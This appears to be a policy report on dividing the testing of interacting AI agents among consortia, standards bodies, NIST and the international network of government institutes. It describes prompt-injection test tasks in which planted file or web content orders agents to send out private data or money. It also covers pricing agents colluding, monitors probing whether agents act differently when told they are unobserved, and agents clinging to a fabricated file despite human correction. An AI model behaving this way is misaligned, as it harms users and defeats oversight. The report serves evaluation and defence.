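Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes could negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. Evaluators would then depend less on contracts with the companies they test, and the institute would learn whether the contracts cover the right risks. Negotiating with several competitors is harder than negotiating with one company, and the seller with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse. If four sellers each provide one agent, evaluators can test six pairs of different agents. If one seller refuses, they can test only three.

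Another proposal is for institutes to specialise. Those in countries with leading AI developers would write the tests that need the deepest access, and might run critical ones on behalf of other institutes. This would save smaller countries a lot of money. It would work less well when a test involves two agents from developers in different countries, because each institute would be close to only one of the developers. The two institutes would have to run the test together, and a third country would have to trust both.

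It can also be hard to separate writing a test from running it or interpreting the result. Someone who interprets a score may need to know how the testers got the model to perform as it did. If a forum writes a test, an institute runs it and a regulator acts on the score, part of that knowledge can be lost at each handover.

### One consortium or several bodies

Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose a consortium that would bring developers and outside evaluators into one organisation. It would mediate between them and governments, set standards quickly, and help regulators judge which evaluators are competent. It would mostly assign tests to others rather than run them itself.

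Under this plan, a developer would apply to the consortium before training a new system. The consortium would classify the system as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by how much computing its training would use. Frontier systems would undergo continuous red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, while fringe systems would face equally strict tests already proven on earlier models. Certified evaluators would each examine the risks they specialise in and recommend approval or rejection. If an evaluator found a new dangerous ability, the consortium would alert other developers and evaluators, coordinate a response such as a pause, and update its standards.

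Several measures would protect the evaluators from pressure. The consortium could fix the price of each test, so that nobody gains by choosing only the easy risks. It could also hide from the developer which evaluator rejected its system, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt this would work in a field where most people know each other. Members with a conflict of interest might belong to the consortium but take no part in its decisions.

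One argument for a single body is that it would reduce the number of relationships to maintain. Suppose there are five developers, ten evaluators and five regulators. If every developer deals with every evaluator and regulator, and every evaluator with every regulator, there are 50 + 25 + 50, or 125, relationships. Tests of interacting agents add another ten, because the developers also have to deal with one another. If each organisation deals only with a central consortium, there are 20.

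One objection to using a consortium as a go-between is that it would reduce the number of negotiations without changing what developers will agree to. A developer that refuses to let a rival's agent interact with its own can refuse a consortium just as easily. Fewer contracts would still save time for companies that are willing to take part but busy.

A single body could also see what everyone is testing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that half of the evaluators might study deception while nobody studies some other serious risk. The gaps would be worse for groups of agents, since separate national programmes would miss most of the 715 groupings counted earlier. However, several independent bodies could make the gaps just as visible by publishing a shared list of what each has tested. The list couldn't make anyone fill a gap, but a voluntary consortium might not be able to either. Some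 duplication is useful in any case, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues want independent teams to check one another's results while the science is new.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that if developers can choose who tests them, evaluators with low standards attract more customers. A consortium that assigns the evaluator removes that choice, but developers may then put pressure on the consortium instead, and they would have only one organisation to influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues look to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries contribute according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Larger contributors have sometimes sought more influence there, mostly without success. CERN doesn't approve or reject commercial products, though, so an AI consortium would probably face stronger pressure.

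Supporters of using several bodies can point out that when one body does all the work, its mistakes affect everyone. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly say that government institutes could become a "single point of failure" if their budgets shrink, and they prefer a field with many evaluators and many sources of money. A consortium could address this by spreading testing among its members, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues intend. That would protect the supply of tests, but a mistake in the rules for certifying evaluators would still affect all of them.

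The need for specialisation is a weaker objection to using a single organisation, because one organisation can have specialised parts. The Geosynthetic Institute, a consortium that works on fabrics used in soil engineering, has separate branches for education, research, information, certification and accreditation. Its members include manufacturers, laboratories and government agencies. However, this mixture is easier to hold together because disputes about soil fabrics rarely involve national security.

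Getting the consortium started may be the biggest problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that an organisation with a broad mandate needs wide support. They suggest that the consortium could begin by writing standards, or with a trial involving a few evaluators and at least one leading developer. A multi-agent trial would need at least two developers to study interactions across companies. They also consider national consortia, which would be easier to set up and better able to enforce their decisions, and a commission, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would assess the evidence without running tests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a regional body for the European Union.

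How many countries need to take part depends on the failure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues contrast AI with organic food, where one country can keep its own labels accurate even if another allows false ones. Unsafe AI in one country can harm people in others, so they want very broad participation. The coffee order is closer to the organic food case, because two countries could agree on a date format and benefit immediately, whatever other countries do. Partial participation would protect people far less against agents that can spread malicious instructions across the internet.

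The consortium's method of sorting systems fits multi-agent risk poorly because it reserves the most demanding tests for systems trained with the most computing power. The coffee agents could run on ordinary models. Each agent would count as a fringe system and might pass its tests, but the order would still go wrong. To catch such failures, a consortium would have to sort combinations of agents by what they do together and how much harm they could cause.

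On balance, the arguments favour coordinating in one place and having several bodies do the testing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the need for coordination matters more than the consortium. They made their proposal when government testing had barely begun. The Network now brings institutes together, so anyone who wants a new organisation has to explain why the Network could not do the job.

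### Who can act in each tier of the Australian framework

Reid and colleagues base their framework on the agents' surroundings. Its three tiers are the situations described earlier: "singular governance", "federated governance" and "open environments". The tiers differ in the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. An organisation moves to another tier by choosing to use its agents there, however capable they are. For each failure, the framework identifies possible controls and who could apply them.

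Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents and can apply every control. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a list of contacts and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that a real list had been damaged and worked only on recovering it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

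The organisation could use several different models so that the agents share fewer blind spots, make such agents exchange structured forms, or give one agent the job of keeping the group on task. It could also save the state of the system regularly and restore the last good version. None of these measures requires an outside body, although one could supply a better test.

A company can easily misjudge which tier it is in. A service desk designed for human customers leaves the first tier as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it. Buying the service desk's agent from a supplier does not change the company's tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

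Federated governance covers agents from several organisations under shared rules. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both sides work within a common framework. For agents, the equivalent would be an agreement on the standards to follow, a way to settle disputes, and the conditions of entry, which could include duties to test agents or disclose information. The participants would also need shared systems for messages, identities and reputations.

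In a marketplace with such an agreement, each company governs its own agents, while the operator or the parties to the agreement watch the population as a whole. They could require every seller to supply monitoring data, check for collusion by looking for prices that move together, and halt trading when a suspicious pattern appears. They could also tell agents that nobody is monitoring them and see whether their behaviour changes. A coffee marketplace could set a standard date format and require each new agent to complete a trial order with another company's agent.

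Standards bodies could write the entry rules for such marketplaces, and institutes or forums could design the trial that agents must pass. This division is an inference from the framework, but it would give international bodies a useful role without requiring them to run the marketplace. The operator would still have to turn away agents that fail, and may be reluctant to do so if it earns a fee on every sale.

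Open environments have no central authority. A company can restrict its agent to a few tools and a narrow goal, which is safer but makes the agent much less useful. Under the alternative, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, agents follow voluntary standards and deal only with others that can prove they follow them too. The coffee buyer's agent would have to find a supplier that follows the standards, check its credentials and exchange messages over infrastructure that both sides trust.

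Much of that infrastructure does not exist yet, or few people use it. It could help prevent Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many. For example, a dishonest supplier could register four identities that vouch for one another, and the buyer's agent could mistake their praise for a good reputation. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one basic credential, linking all of a person's agents to that person, and looking for clusters of false identities. The buyer can't do any of this alone. An organization has to issue credentials that people in other countries accept, and none appears to have that job.

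Reid and colleagues identify similar gaps across the framework, including a lack of methods for multi-agent evaluation and of standards for agents' identities. They also find coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Industry forums are voluntary coalitions, so these gaps limit what even a very good forum could achieve. Some techniques for overseeing agents also rely on features of today's models that may not last. Reading agents' written reasoning is probably one such technique, because a future model might not write down its reasons in a form people can follow.

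The framework shows governments which tasks no one is doing, but it makes no policy recommendations and leaves governments to decide who should do them. It also leaves out failures in which people break rules they agreed to. That limit is sensible for a study of agents, but a division of labour has to cover such failures. If a seller agrees to a rule against collusion and then switches off the safeguard, better tests may reveal the problem, but only a marketplace operator, a court or a regulator can act on it.

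### Five actions that nobody has been assigned

The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 memo sets out five areas for action:

- identify: develop standard identities for agents, registries of models, and ways to trace who is responsible;
- evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fall into conflict, collude or yield to hostile influence;
- monitor: watch systems continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act;
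- report: create ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures;
- incentivise: use liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

The foundation's announcement of the memo assigns none of these to a particular body. It calls for developers, deployers, evaluators, policymakers and regulators to work together, which is reasonable but leaves each of them free to wait for the others. The follow-up seminar on 10 September 2026 discussed who should do what, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's page on the event gives no allocation. The speakers included Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee on AI, and Patricia Paskov of AVERI, which works on AI evaluation. No speaker was listed as affiliated with a government institute or a forum of AI developers, two of the groups that would have to accept any allocation.

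The five actions depend on one another, so it is risky to assign each to a different body without coordinating their work. To sample the most common groups of agents, testers need to know which agents interact, and that requires agent identities and monitoring. Incident reports show which failures are worth testing for. Liability rules work only if someone can trace the harm to an agent and its owner. Hammond and colleagues also treat evaluation as one part of a larger task, alongside new forms of documentation, infrastructure for agents and liability rules. They look to financial markets for lessons because regulators there already deal with automated systems that react to one another.

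### Tasks and bodies

The table below combines the proposals with the criteria. "Done now" means that the body already has the role in AI testing generally, though not necessarily in testing interacting agents. "Proposed" means that a named source suggests the role, usually for single AI systems. "Inferred" means that the role follows from the criteria but none of these sources assigns it. Of the 36 cells, 22 are inferred, including every cell for standards bodies.

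| Task | Standards bodies | The Network and its institutes | Industry forums | Other actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on terms and message formats | Inferred: lead the work | Inferred: report terms that cause failures in tests | Inferred: try out drafts | Proposed by Reid and colleagues: trading companies agree on a vocabulary |
| Write tests | Inferred: publish methods once they are stable | Done now: publish shared findings on testing | Done now: MLCommons publishes benchmarks | Proposed by Thurnherr and colleagues: outside evaluators write tests with grants |
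| Obtain access to agents | Inferred: no role | Proposed by Thurnherr and colleagues: negotiate for outside evaluators | Inferred: agree on terms among members | Proposed by Thurnherr and colleagues: public authorities require access |
| Run joint tests | Inferred: no role | Done now: some institutes test together | Inferred: host tests among members | Proposed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues: certified evaluators run assigned tests |
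| Approve evaluators | Inferred: write the requirements | Proposed by Thurnherr and colleagues: accredit outside evaluators | Inferred: no role, because of conflicts of interest | Proposed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues: a consortium certifies them |
| Identify agents and their owners | Inferred: write an identity standard | Inferred: test whether identities can be forged | Inferred: adopt the standard among members | Proposed by Reid and colleagues: shared infrastructure links agents to their owners |
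| Monitor live interactions | Inferred: define what to record | Inferred: advise on warning signs | Inferred: agree on what members will share | Proposed by Reid and colleagues: shared frameworks monitor all participating agents |
| Share warnings | Inferred: write a common report format | Inferred: pass warnings between governments | Inferred: warn members | Proposed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues: a consortium alerts developers and evaluators |
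| Make tests compulsory | Inferred: supply text that laws can cite | Inferred: advise regulators | Inferred: bind members only | Proposed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues: governments require tests before release |

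## What standards bodies can contribute

The coffee order could have gone through if both companies had adopted two existing standards. ISO 8601 puts the year first in a date, then the month, then the day, so the buyer's form would have given the date as 2026-03-07, which the supplier could not have mistaken for 3 July. The United Nations' list of trade codes has separate entries for a bag (BG) and a crate (CR).

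Standards bodies are good at settling conventions such as date formats, which matter for testing as well as for trade. If one agent puts the day first and the other puts the month first, they will misread 132 dates a year without detecting the error, because the day and month are different numbers and both are 12 or lower. On another 221 dates, one number is above 12, so the receiving agent can detect the error. A tester who used only delivery dates after the 12th would therefore never find the undetected misreadings. A standard could require testers to report which dates they used, so that readers could spot the gap.

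### How a committee makes a standard

ISO and IEC follow much the same procedure for most standards:

1. Proposal: a national member or a committee proposes a project. The committee's members vote on whether to start it and name experts who will do the work.
2. Drafting: the experts form a working group and write a text.
3. Committee draft: national members send comments, and the working group answers them.
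4. Enquiry: national members vote on a revised draft. It needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.
5. Publication: the text comes out, after a further vote if the working group has changed its substance.
6. Review: at least every five years, members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

ISO puts new projects on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, and most of the new projects it listed in August 2026 are on the 36-month track (ISO, 2026). The vote on a proposal alone usually takes 12 weeks. A project that misses its limit date faces cancellation the next day, though committees can ask for more time.

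AI projects have been no quicker. SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly, approved the plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 and published the standard 38 months later, in December 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). In April 2024 it gave an amendment to its AI vocabulary a 36-month timetable, with publication due in October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). A taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities is taking longer. SC 42 agreed to put it to a vote in April 2023. In October 2024, over an objection from the United Kingdom, SC 42 supported a nine-month extension that moved the planned publication to April 2027 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

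Agents change much faster than that. If an agent has a 10% chance of changing in any month, as in the earlier example, the chance that it stays the same for 36 months is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%.

Committees can also publish less formal documents. A technical specification can contain requirements but doesn't need an enquiry vote, and a publicly available specification needs only a simple majority of the committee. A technical report describes the state of a subject without setting requirements. An international workshop agreement comes from an open workshop, so its organisers don't need a standing committee. These routes can be quicker, but most of the technical specifications proposed in ISO's August list are also on the 36-month track.

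### What belongs in a standard

Standards bodies could start with vocabulary, because testers do not yet count agents in the same way. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, discussed below, three US agencies allow that one agent system may contain several sub-agents. Yang and colleagues would count those sub-agents separately if others can address them separately. One tester could therefore count a planner with four helpers as one agent and another could count it as five, so their figures for failures per agent would not be comparable, even for the same run.

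Standards bodies could also standardise test documentation. A standard could require every report to state the versions of the agents, their full instructions, who could see what, and how many times the group ran, without committing anyone to a particular test. This documentation would have helped in the pricing experiments described earlier, where a sentence in the instructions could change whether sellers' agents kept prices high.

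*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, warns of a "crisis of review", in which agents produce more work than the people responsible for it can check. It proposes that an agent should supply evidence that its actions are safe, judged against an agreed model of its surroundings and agreed safety criteria. Civil engineers already work this way, with physics models, load limits and design files. When agents interact, their surroundings are harder to model because they consist largely of other people's agents.

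Standards can also set requirements for laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025 already covers the competence of testing laboratories in general, and SC 42 has a joint working group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. A laboratory that tests groups of agents should also be able to show that agents meant to work alone cannot reach one another and that none of them can alter the log. OpenAI's environment met neither condition in July 2026.

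The test scenarios, the choice of counterparts and the pass mark are much less suitable for a standard. They go out of date as the agents change, and publishing them can spoil them. Once a standard contains the exact orders a buyer's agent must handle, developers can train on those orders, and the agent may pass without being able to handle any others. A standard could instead require the tester to use scenarios the developer has not seen, and leave another body to write and replace them. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it keeps out of their reach.

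### Current work on agents

SC 42 has the broadest mandate, but its known projects on testing deal mainly with AI systems one at a time. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 on testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) lists benchmarking and red teaming as the proposed standard's subjects, and neither requires a second agent. Another project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in AI systems. SC 42 clarified that project's scope in October 2024 to cover common capabilities and an information model for logs, but did not mention exchanges between systems.

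The highlights that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) published from its May meeting include the metaverse, brain-like computing and 3D printing, but not agents. ISO's new proposals in August included no project from SC 42. Experts may still be studying agents informally, and JTC 1 ran a survey over the summer to find topics for future standards. JTC 1 would be a good place for a project on agents, because voting members from 25 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, are listed for its May meeting.

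The ITU has gone further by covering interaction between agents. On 29 August 2026 it approved F.748.93, *Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability*. Interoperability means that agents can exchange messages and act on them. But the coffee agents were interoperable in that sense, since the form arrived and the supplier's agent acted on it.

| Body | Relevant work | Does it cover interaction between agents? |
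|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Testing generative AI (proposed in 2026); logging events in AI systems | Not in the stated subject of either project |
| ISO's committee on distributed ledgers | A governance framework for agents' trustworthiness, with voting due to end on 30 October 2026 | Possibly, but it is only a proposal |
| ITU | F.748.93 on agent interoperability, approved in August 2026 | Yes, for making agents work together |
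| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Standards to support the European Union's AI Act | Unclear |
| ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body | Baseline security requirements for AI systems | Unclear; the requirements are mainly for individual systems |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | An older language for messages between software agents; a project on interfaces for language-model agents | Yes, for messages |
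| IETF, which writes internet protocols | Protocols for software's identity and permissions | Partly, where one program calls another |
| W3C, which writes web standards | A community group on agent protocols | Yes, as an aim, but community groups cannot issue W3C standards |

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, cooperates with SC 42 under the Vienna Agreement, so either committee can adopt the other's texts. JTC 21's standards can carry legal weight in Europe that ordinary ISO standards lack. Committee drafts do not circulate freely, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of them deal with groups of agents.

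Standards for communication between agents are not new. Around the turn of the century, FIPA, an organisation that later became part of IEEE, developed a message language for agents. The language defines what an agent does by sending a message, such as making a request, a proposal or a refusal. It leaves the meaning of the words inside the message to a separate agreement, so two agents could follow it perfectly and still disagree about a date.

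The entries in the table that clearly address interaction cover how agents connect. No international standards body appears to have published a method for deciding whether a connected group of agents behaves well. China may be closer to a practical test. The ITU report describes an agent testbed at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, that supports tests of protocols, benchmarks, collaboration and security. The report gives no results for the collaboration tests.

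### The American initiative and NIST AI 800-2

Much of the detailed work comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a national agency whose AI guidelines are voluntary. They become international standards only if a body such as ISO takes them up, and the United States votes at ISO through a separate organisation, ANSI. NIST nevertheless writes with that route in mind. Slides it presented in March (NIST, 2026) describe its "Zero Drafts" pilot, in which it prepares a text with outside contributors before anyone submits it to a standards body. The first two subjects are documentation of models and datasets, and testing. A committee that receives a nearly complete draft could skip some of the drafting, but it would still have to reach agreement and vote.

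NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds what each involves:

- Industry-led standards: NIST hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, and the government promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
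- Open protocols: NIST looks for barriers that stop agents' protocols from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source protocols.
- Research: NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, both to people and to other agents, and develops security evaluations.

By late October the initiative had mainly produced consultations and early guidance. NIST received about 400 responses to its questions on agent security, and in March it listed guidelines on the subject as forthcoming. Its paper on agents' identity drew more than 600 responses and led to two blog posts, in August and October. This work addresses security and, to some extent, miscoordination, but offers no way to test for conflict or collusion. Other countries may also hesitate to adopt work whose stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance". The centre has since become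 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a presidential order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

CAISI's main document on evaluation, NIST AI 800-2, is older than the initiative. NIST invited comments on the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software scores. The draft covers language models and agent systems, and CAISI wrote it for technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators. CAISI does not appear to have issued a final version.

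The draft has three parts. In the first, evaluators define what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks. For the coffee order, the objective might be to learn how often two agents complete an order that both companies understand in the same way. A benchmark that checked only whether the buyer's agent filled in the form would not measure this.

The second part covers setting up and running the evaluation. For agents, this includes the software around the model and the closed-off setting in which it acts. The Network's July 2026 guidance leaves out agentic evaluations and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for those details (NAAIMES, 2026). The third part covers analysing and reporting the results. A good report on the coffee test would give the success rate and its uncertainty.

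Commenters on the NIST draft found gaps even in its coverage of single agents. Researchers at Princeton University pointed out that it concentrates on measuring capability, and asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. In it, NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which divide the variation in scores among several sources. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Testers could extend such a model to pairs of agents, although NIST designed it for models tested alone:

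log-odds of success = average + buyer's effect + supplier's effect + pair effect + task effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The pair effect is what remains after accounting for each agent's general ability. For example, suppose there are two buyers' agents and two suppliers' agents, and in each group one agent writes dates with the day first and the other with the month first. Pairs that use the same format complete 98% of orders, and pairs that use different formats complete 64%. Each agent then averages 81% across its two partners, so all four have the same individual score. A reporting standard that required only one score per agent would hide the date-format clash, which appears only in the pair effect.

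### Identifying agents and recording what they did

In a simulation, the tester names every agent and keeps the log, so they know which agent sent each message. Testers no longer have that certainty when agents from different companies interact outside the laboratory, so they need reliable identifiers to work out which combination of agents failed, whether the same two have met before, and whether either has changed since the last test. Without identifiers, they can't tell whose agent did what or report the result to the company that could fix the fault.

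Many agents currently act under a person's name. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, the first of NIST's two blog posts, argues that agents should have their own identities. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese summary of the post, explains that shared credentials make it hard to tell who took an action. If the coffee buyer's agent logs in with the purchasing manager's password, the supplier's records will show an order from the manager. Anyone using those records to count agents' mistakes would miss a mistake in that order.

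Asking a person to approve each action does not solve the problem. @IT reports that people who receive constant requests may start to approve them by reflex, so a logged approval is weak evidence that anyone checked. NIST points to an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" beforehand and the system stops any agent that deviates from it. Testers could also use the plan to compare what each agent did with what its owner had allowed.

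Several of the building blocks exist. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists OAuth, a widely used method for granting software limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives programs verifiable identities. Transaction Tokens, which @IT also mentions, pass information about permissions along a chain of programs. Their designers intended them for a single trusted domain, such as one company's systems, so the coffee order would also need a way to carry that information between two companies.

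It is less clear how long an agent's identity should last. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked whether an identity should be permanent or tied to a task. Short-lived credentials do less damage if stolen. But a tester looking for collusion has to follow the same agents over many rounds, which is impossible if each agent gets a new name every round. A permanent identifier for each agent, combined with a temporary credential for each task, would serve both purposes.

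In October, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its actions should be kept in a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and will share what it learns with standards bodies.

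Logs also matter when agents act outside their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. One is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The document's definition of an incident covers actions by "one or more" agents, but the practices are for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, so they do not provide a common log for two companies whose agents deal with each other.

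A minimal record of one exchange could look like the table below. Each company keeps its own copy. The format is an illustration and does not come from a published standard.

| Field | Buyer's record | Supplier's record |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange and message | Order 4417, message 1 | Order 4417, message 1 |
| Sender and version | Buyer's agent, 3.2 | Buyer's agent, 3.2 |
| Recipient and version | Supplier's agent, 1.9 | Supplier's agent, 1.9 |
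| Responsible organisations | Café company; coffee supplier | Café company; coffee supplier |
| Own agent's authority | Order up to $5,000 of goods | Accept orders up to $20,000 |
| Time (UTC) | Sent 2026-02-20, 09:14:05 | Received 2026-02-20, 09:14:06 |
| Fingerprint of message | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Meaning entered in own system | 18 bags on 2026-03-07 | 18 crates on 2026-07-03 |
| Action taken | Marked order as placed | Reserved 18 crates |
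| Proof of origin | Café company's digital signature | Coffee supplier's digital signature |

The fingerprint is a code that a program calculates from the message (a real one would be much longer). Any change to the message almost certainly changes the code. Here the two fingerprints match, so both agents handled the same message, and the fault lies in how they interpreted it. If the fingerprints differed, the tester would look for what altered the message in transit. If the supplier had no record, the message might have got lost, or the supplier might be withholding the record. The signatures make it hard for either company to change its account later.

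The companies can keep the message private and show it only to a tester or a court. They should add a random number before calculating the fingerprint, because a rival could otherwise guess the contents of a short order form by trying likely combinations. The version has to cover the agent's instructions and tools as well as its model. The meaning should come from the order the company's system stored, since an agent asked to explain itself might give a wrong answer.

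A message log would not have revealed collusion between the petrol stations' pricing programs, because they exchanged no messages while margins rose. To detect that kind of failure, testers need each seller's prices over time, recorded under an identifier that stays the same. The reliability of identifiers also depends on whoever issues them. If nobody checks applicants, one agent can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack, and the records will still look in order.

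### Whether it is too early

Writing standards now could make immature methods hard to change. For example, a collusion test designed for pairs of identical agents would miss collusion in the mixed pairs described earlier, and correcting the test could take another three years. Companies that had paid for the test or built products around it would have a reason to resist the change.

Supporters of early work reply that committees can settle terms and reporting first. A tester can record which agents took part and what their instructions were without knowing the best test for collusion. Researchers also need that information to find the best test, because otherwise they can't tell whether two studies got different results for the same agents or tested different ones. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, reports that officials in Singapore want standard-setting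 to begin earlier to keep pace with the technology. Singapore was promoting its own proposal at the time, but the timetables above support the point, since a project that starts after the methods have matured will deliver its standard about three years later.

The case for setting standards early is stronger for reporting than for terms. Definitions can be premature. The US government changed its word for the whole field within a year of launching an initiative with "AI" in its name. A permanent format for agents' identities would also be risky while NIST is still asking how long an identity should last. A list of facts to report is safer because a committee can add an item without making old reports useless.

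A technical specification could require a short list of fields, and a technical report could describe several ways of testing groups of agents without choosing among them. Neither would include scenarios or pass marks. This division is an inference from how the documents work, and no standards body appears to have adopted it.

The ITU report recommends starting security standards for multi-agent systems with the single agent. That makes sense for permissions, which each company can set for itself. But if committees finish the work on single agents before they look at groups, two consecutive 36-month projects would take until late 2032. The order matters for logging because adding the other agent's identity to a log format is easy while the format is a draft, but once companies have built their systems around the published version, every company has to change its systems.

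## What the network of government institutes can contribute

The Network can try out a method much faster than a standards committee can agree on one. It ran three joint tests in about eight months, while most of ISO's new projects have a three-year timetable. Its members also run tests themselves, so they can find out whether a protocol for interacting agents works before a committee writes it into a standard.

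The Network began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members confirmed a new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The new name omits the word "safety", and the members now concentrate on the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

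The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) coordinates the Network in 2026. According to UK AISI's February 2026 statement, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the coordinator leads the work of turning members' experience into detailed guidance.

### The third joint test

The first two joint tests, in November 2024 and February 2025, used conversational tasks. The third tested agents, and its main findings came out in July 2025, followed by the full report in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test as the largest the members had run. Every member took part except the United States, which contributed indirectly because one of the benchmarks ran on software from CAISI. The report identifies the models only by letters because the members wanted to learn how to test agents more than to find out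 which model did best.

The test had two strands. Singapore led the one on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity. (The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader of the exercise.)

Singapore's strand covered nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models acted as agents. Model A was larger and closed, and Model B was smaller, with open weights, which means that anyone can download and run it. Each model attempted 156 tasks in each language, once per task, with simulated tools. The tasks were of three kinds:

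- Malicious request: the user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. A safe agent refuses.
- Planted instruction: the user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains an order to send private data or the user's money to a third party. A safe agent does the task and ignores the order.
- Unclear or risky request: the user wants something harmless that the agent could handle badly, such as sending information to a contact whose name several people share. A safe agent asks which person the user means.

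Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the previous test, which covered conversation, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The comparison is rough because both the models and the tasks had changed, but it suggests that a model can be safe in conversation and may still be much less safe as an agent.

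An agent failed if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless request or could not operate the tools, so these pass rates don't mean that Model A did harm in more than half of its runs. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in technical failure.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Model B did about 8 percentage points better on the leakage tasks in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the models were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

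The sample was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, chance alone gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points in either direction, so most differences between neighbouring languages in the ranking are too small to mean much.

### Disagreement between automated judges and people

Two further models, C and D, served as automated judges, reading the record of what an agent had done and marking it as a pass or a fail. People from the institutes who knew the language then marked the same records. On average, Model C disagreed with them on about 23% of the tasks and Model D on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement rates for individual languages ranged from 15% to 41%.

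Some of the disagreements were clear mistakes by the judges. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Other disagreements were about what counts as a failure. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

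A judge's disagreement rate with people does not show how far off its overall pass rate is, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose people pass 46 of 100 runs and the judge disagrees with them on 23. If the judge passes all 23 and people fail them, its pass rate is 69%. If 12 of its errors are too lenient and 11 too strict, its pass rate is 47%, almost the same as the human rate.

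This makes comparisons between countries risky. Model C disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language. If all its errors were lenient, it could pass 61% of runs in one language and 82% in another when people had passed 46% in both. Someone who saw only the judge's scores could not tell that the agents had behaved equally well. In practice, the judges were lenient in most languages, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people. Model D judged all nine languages, although its developer claims support only for English.

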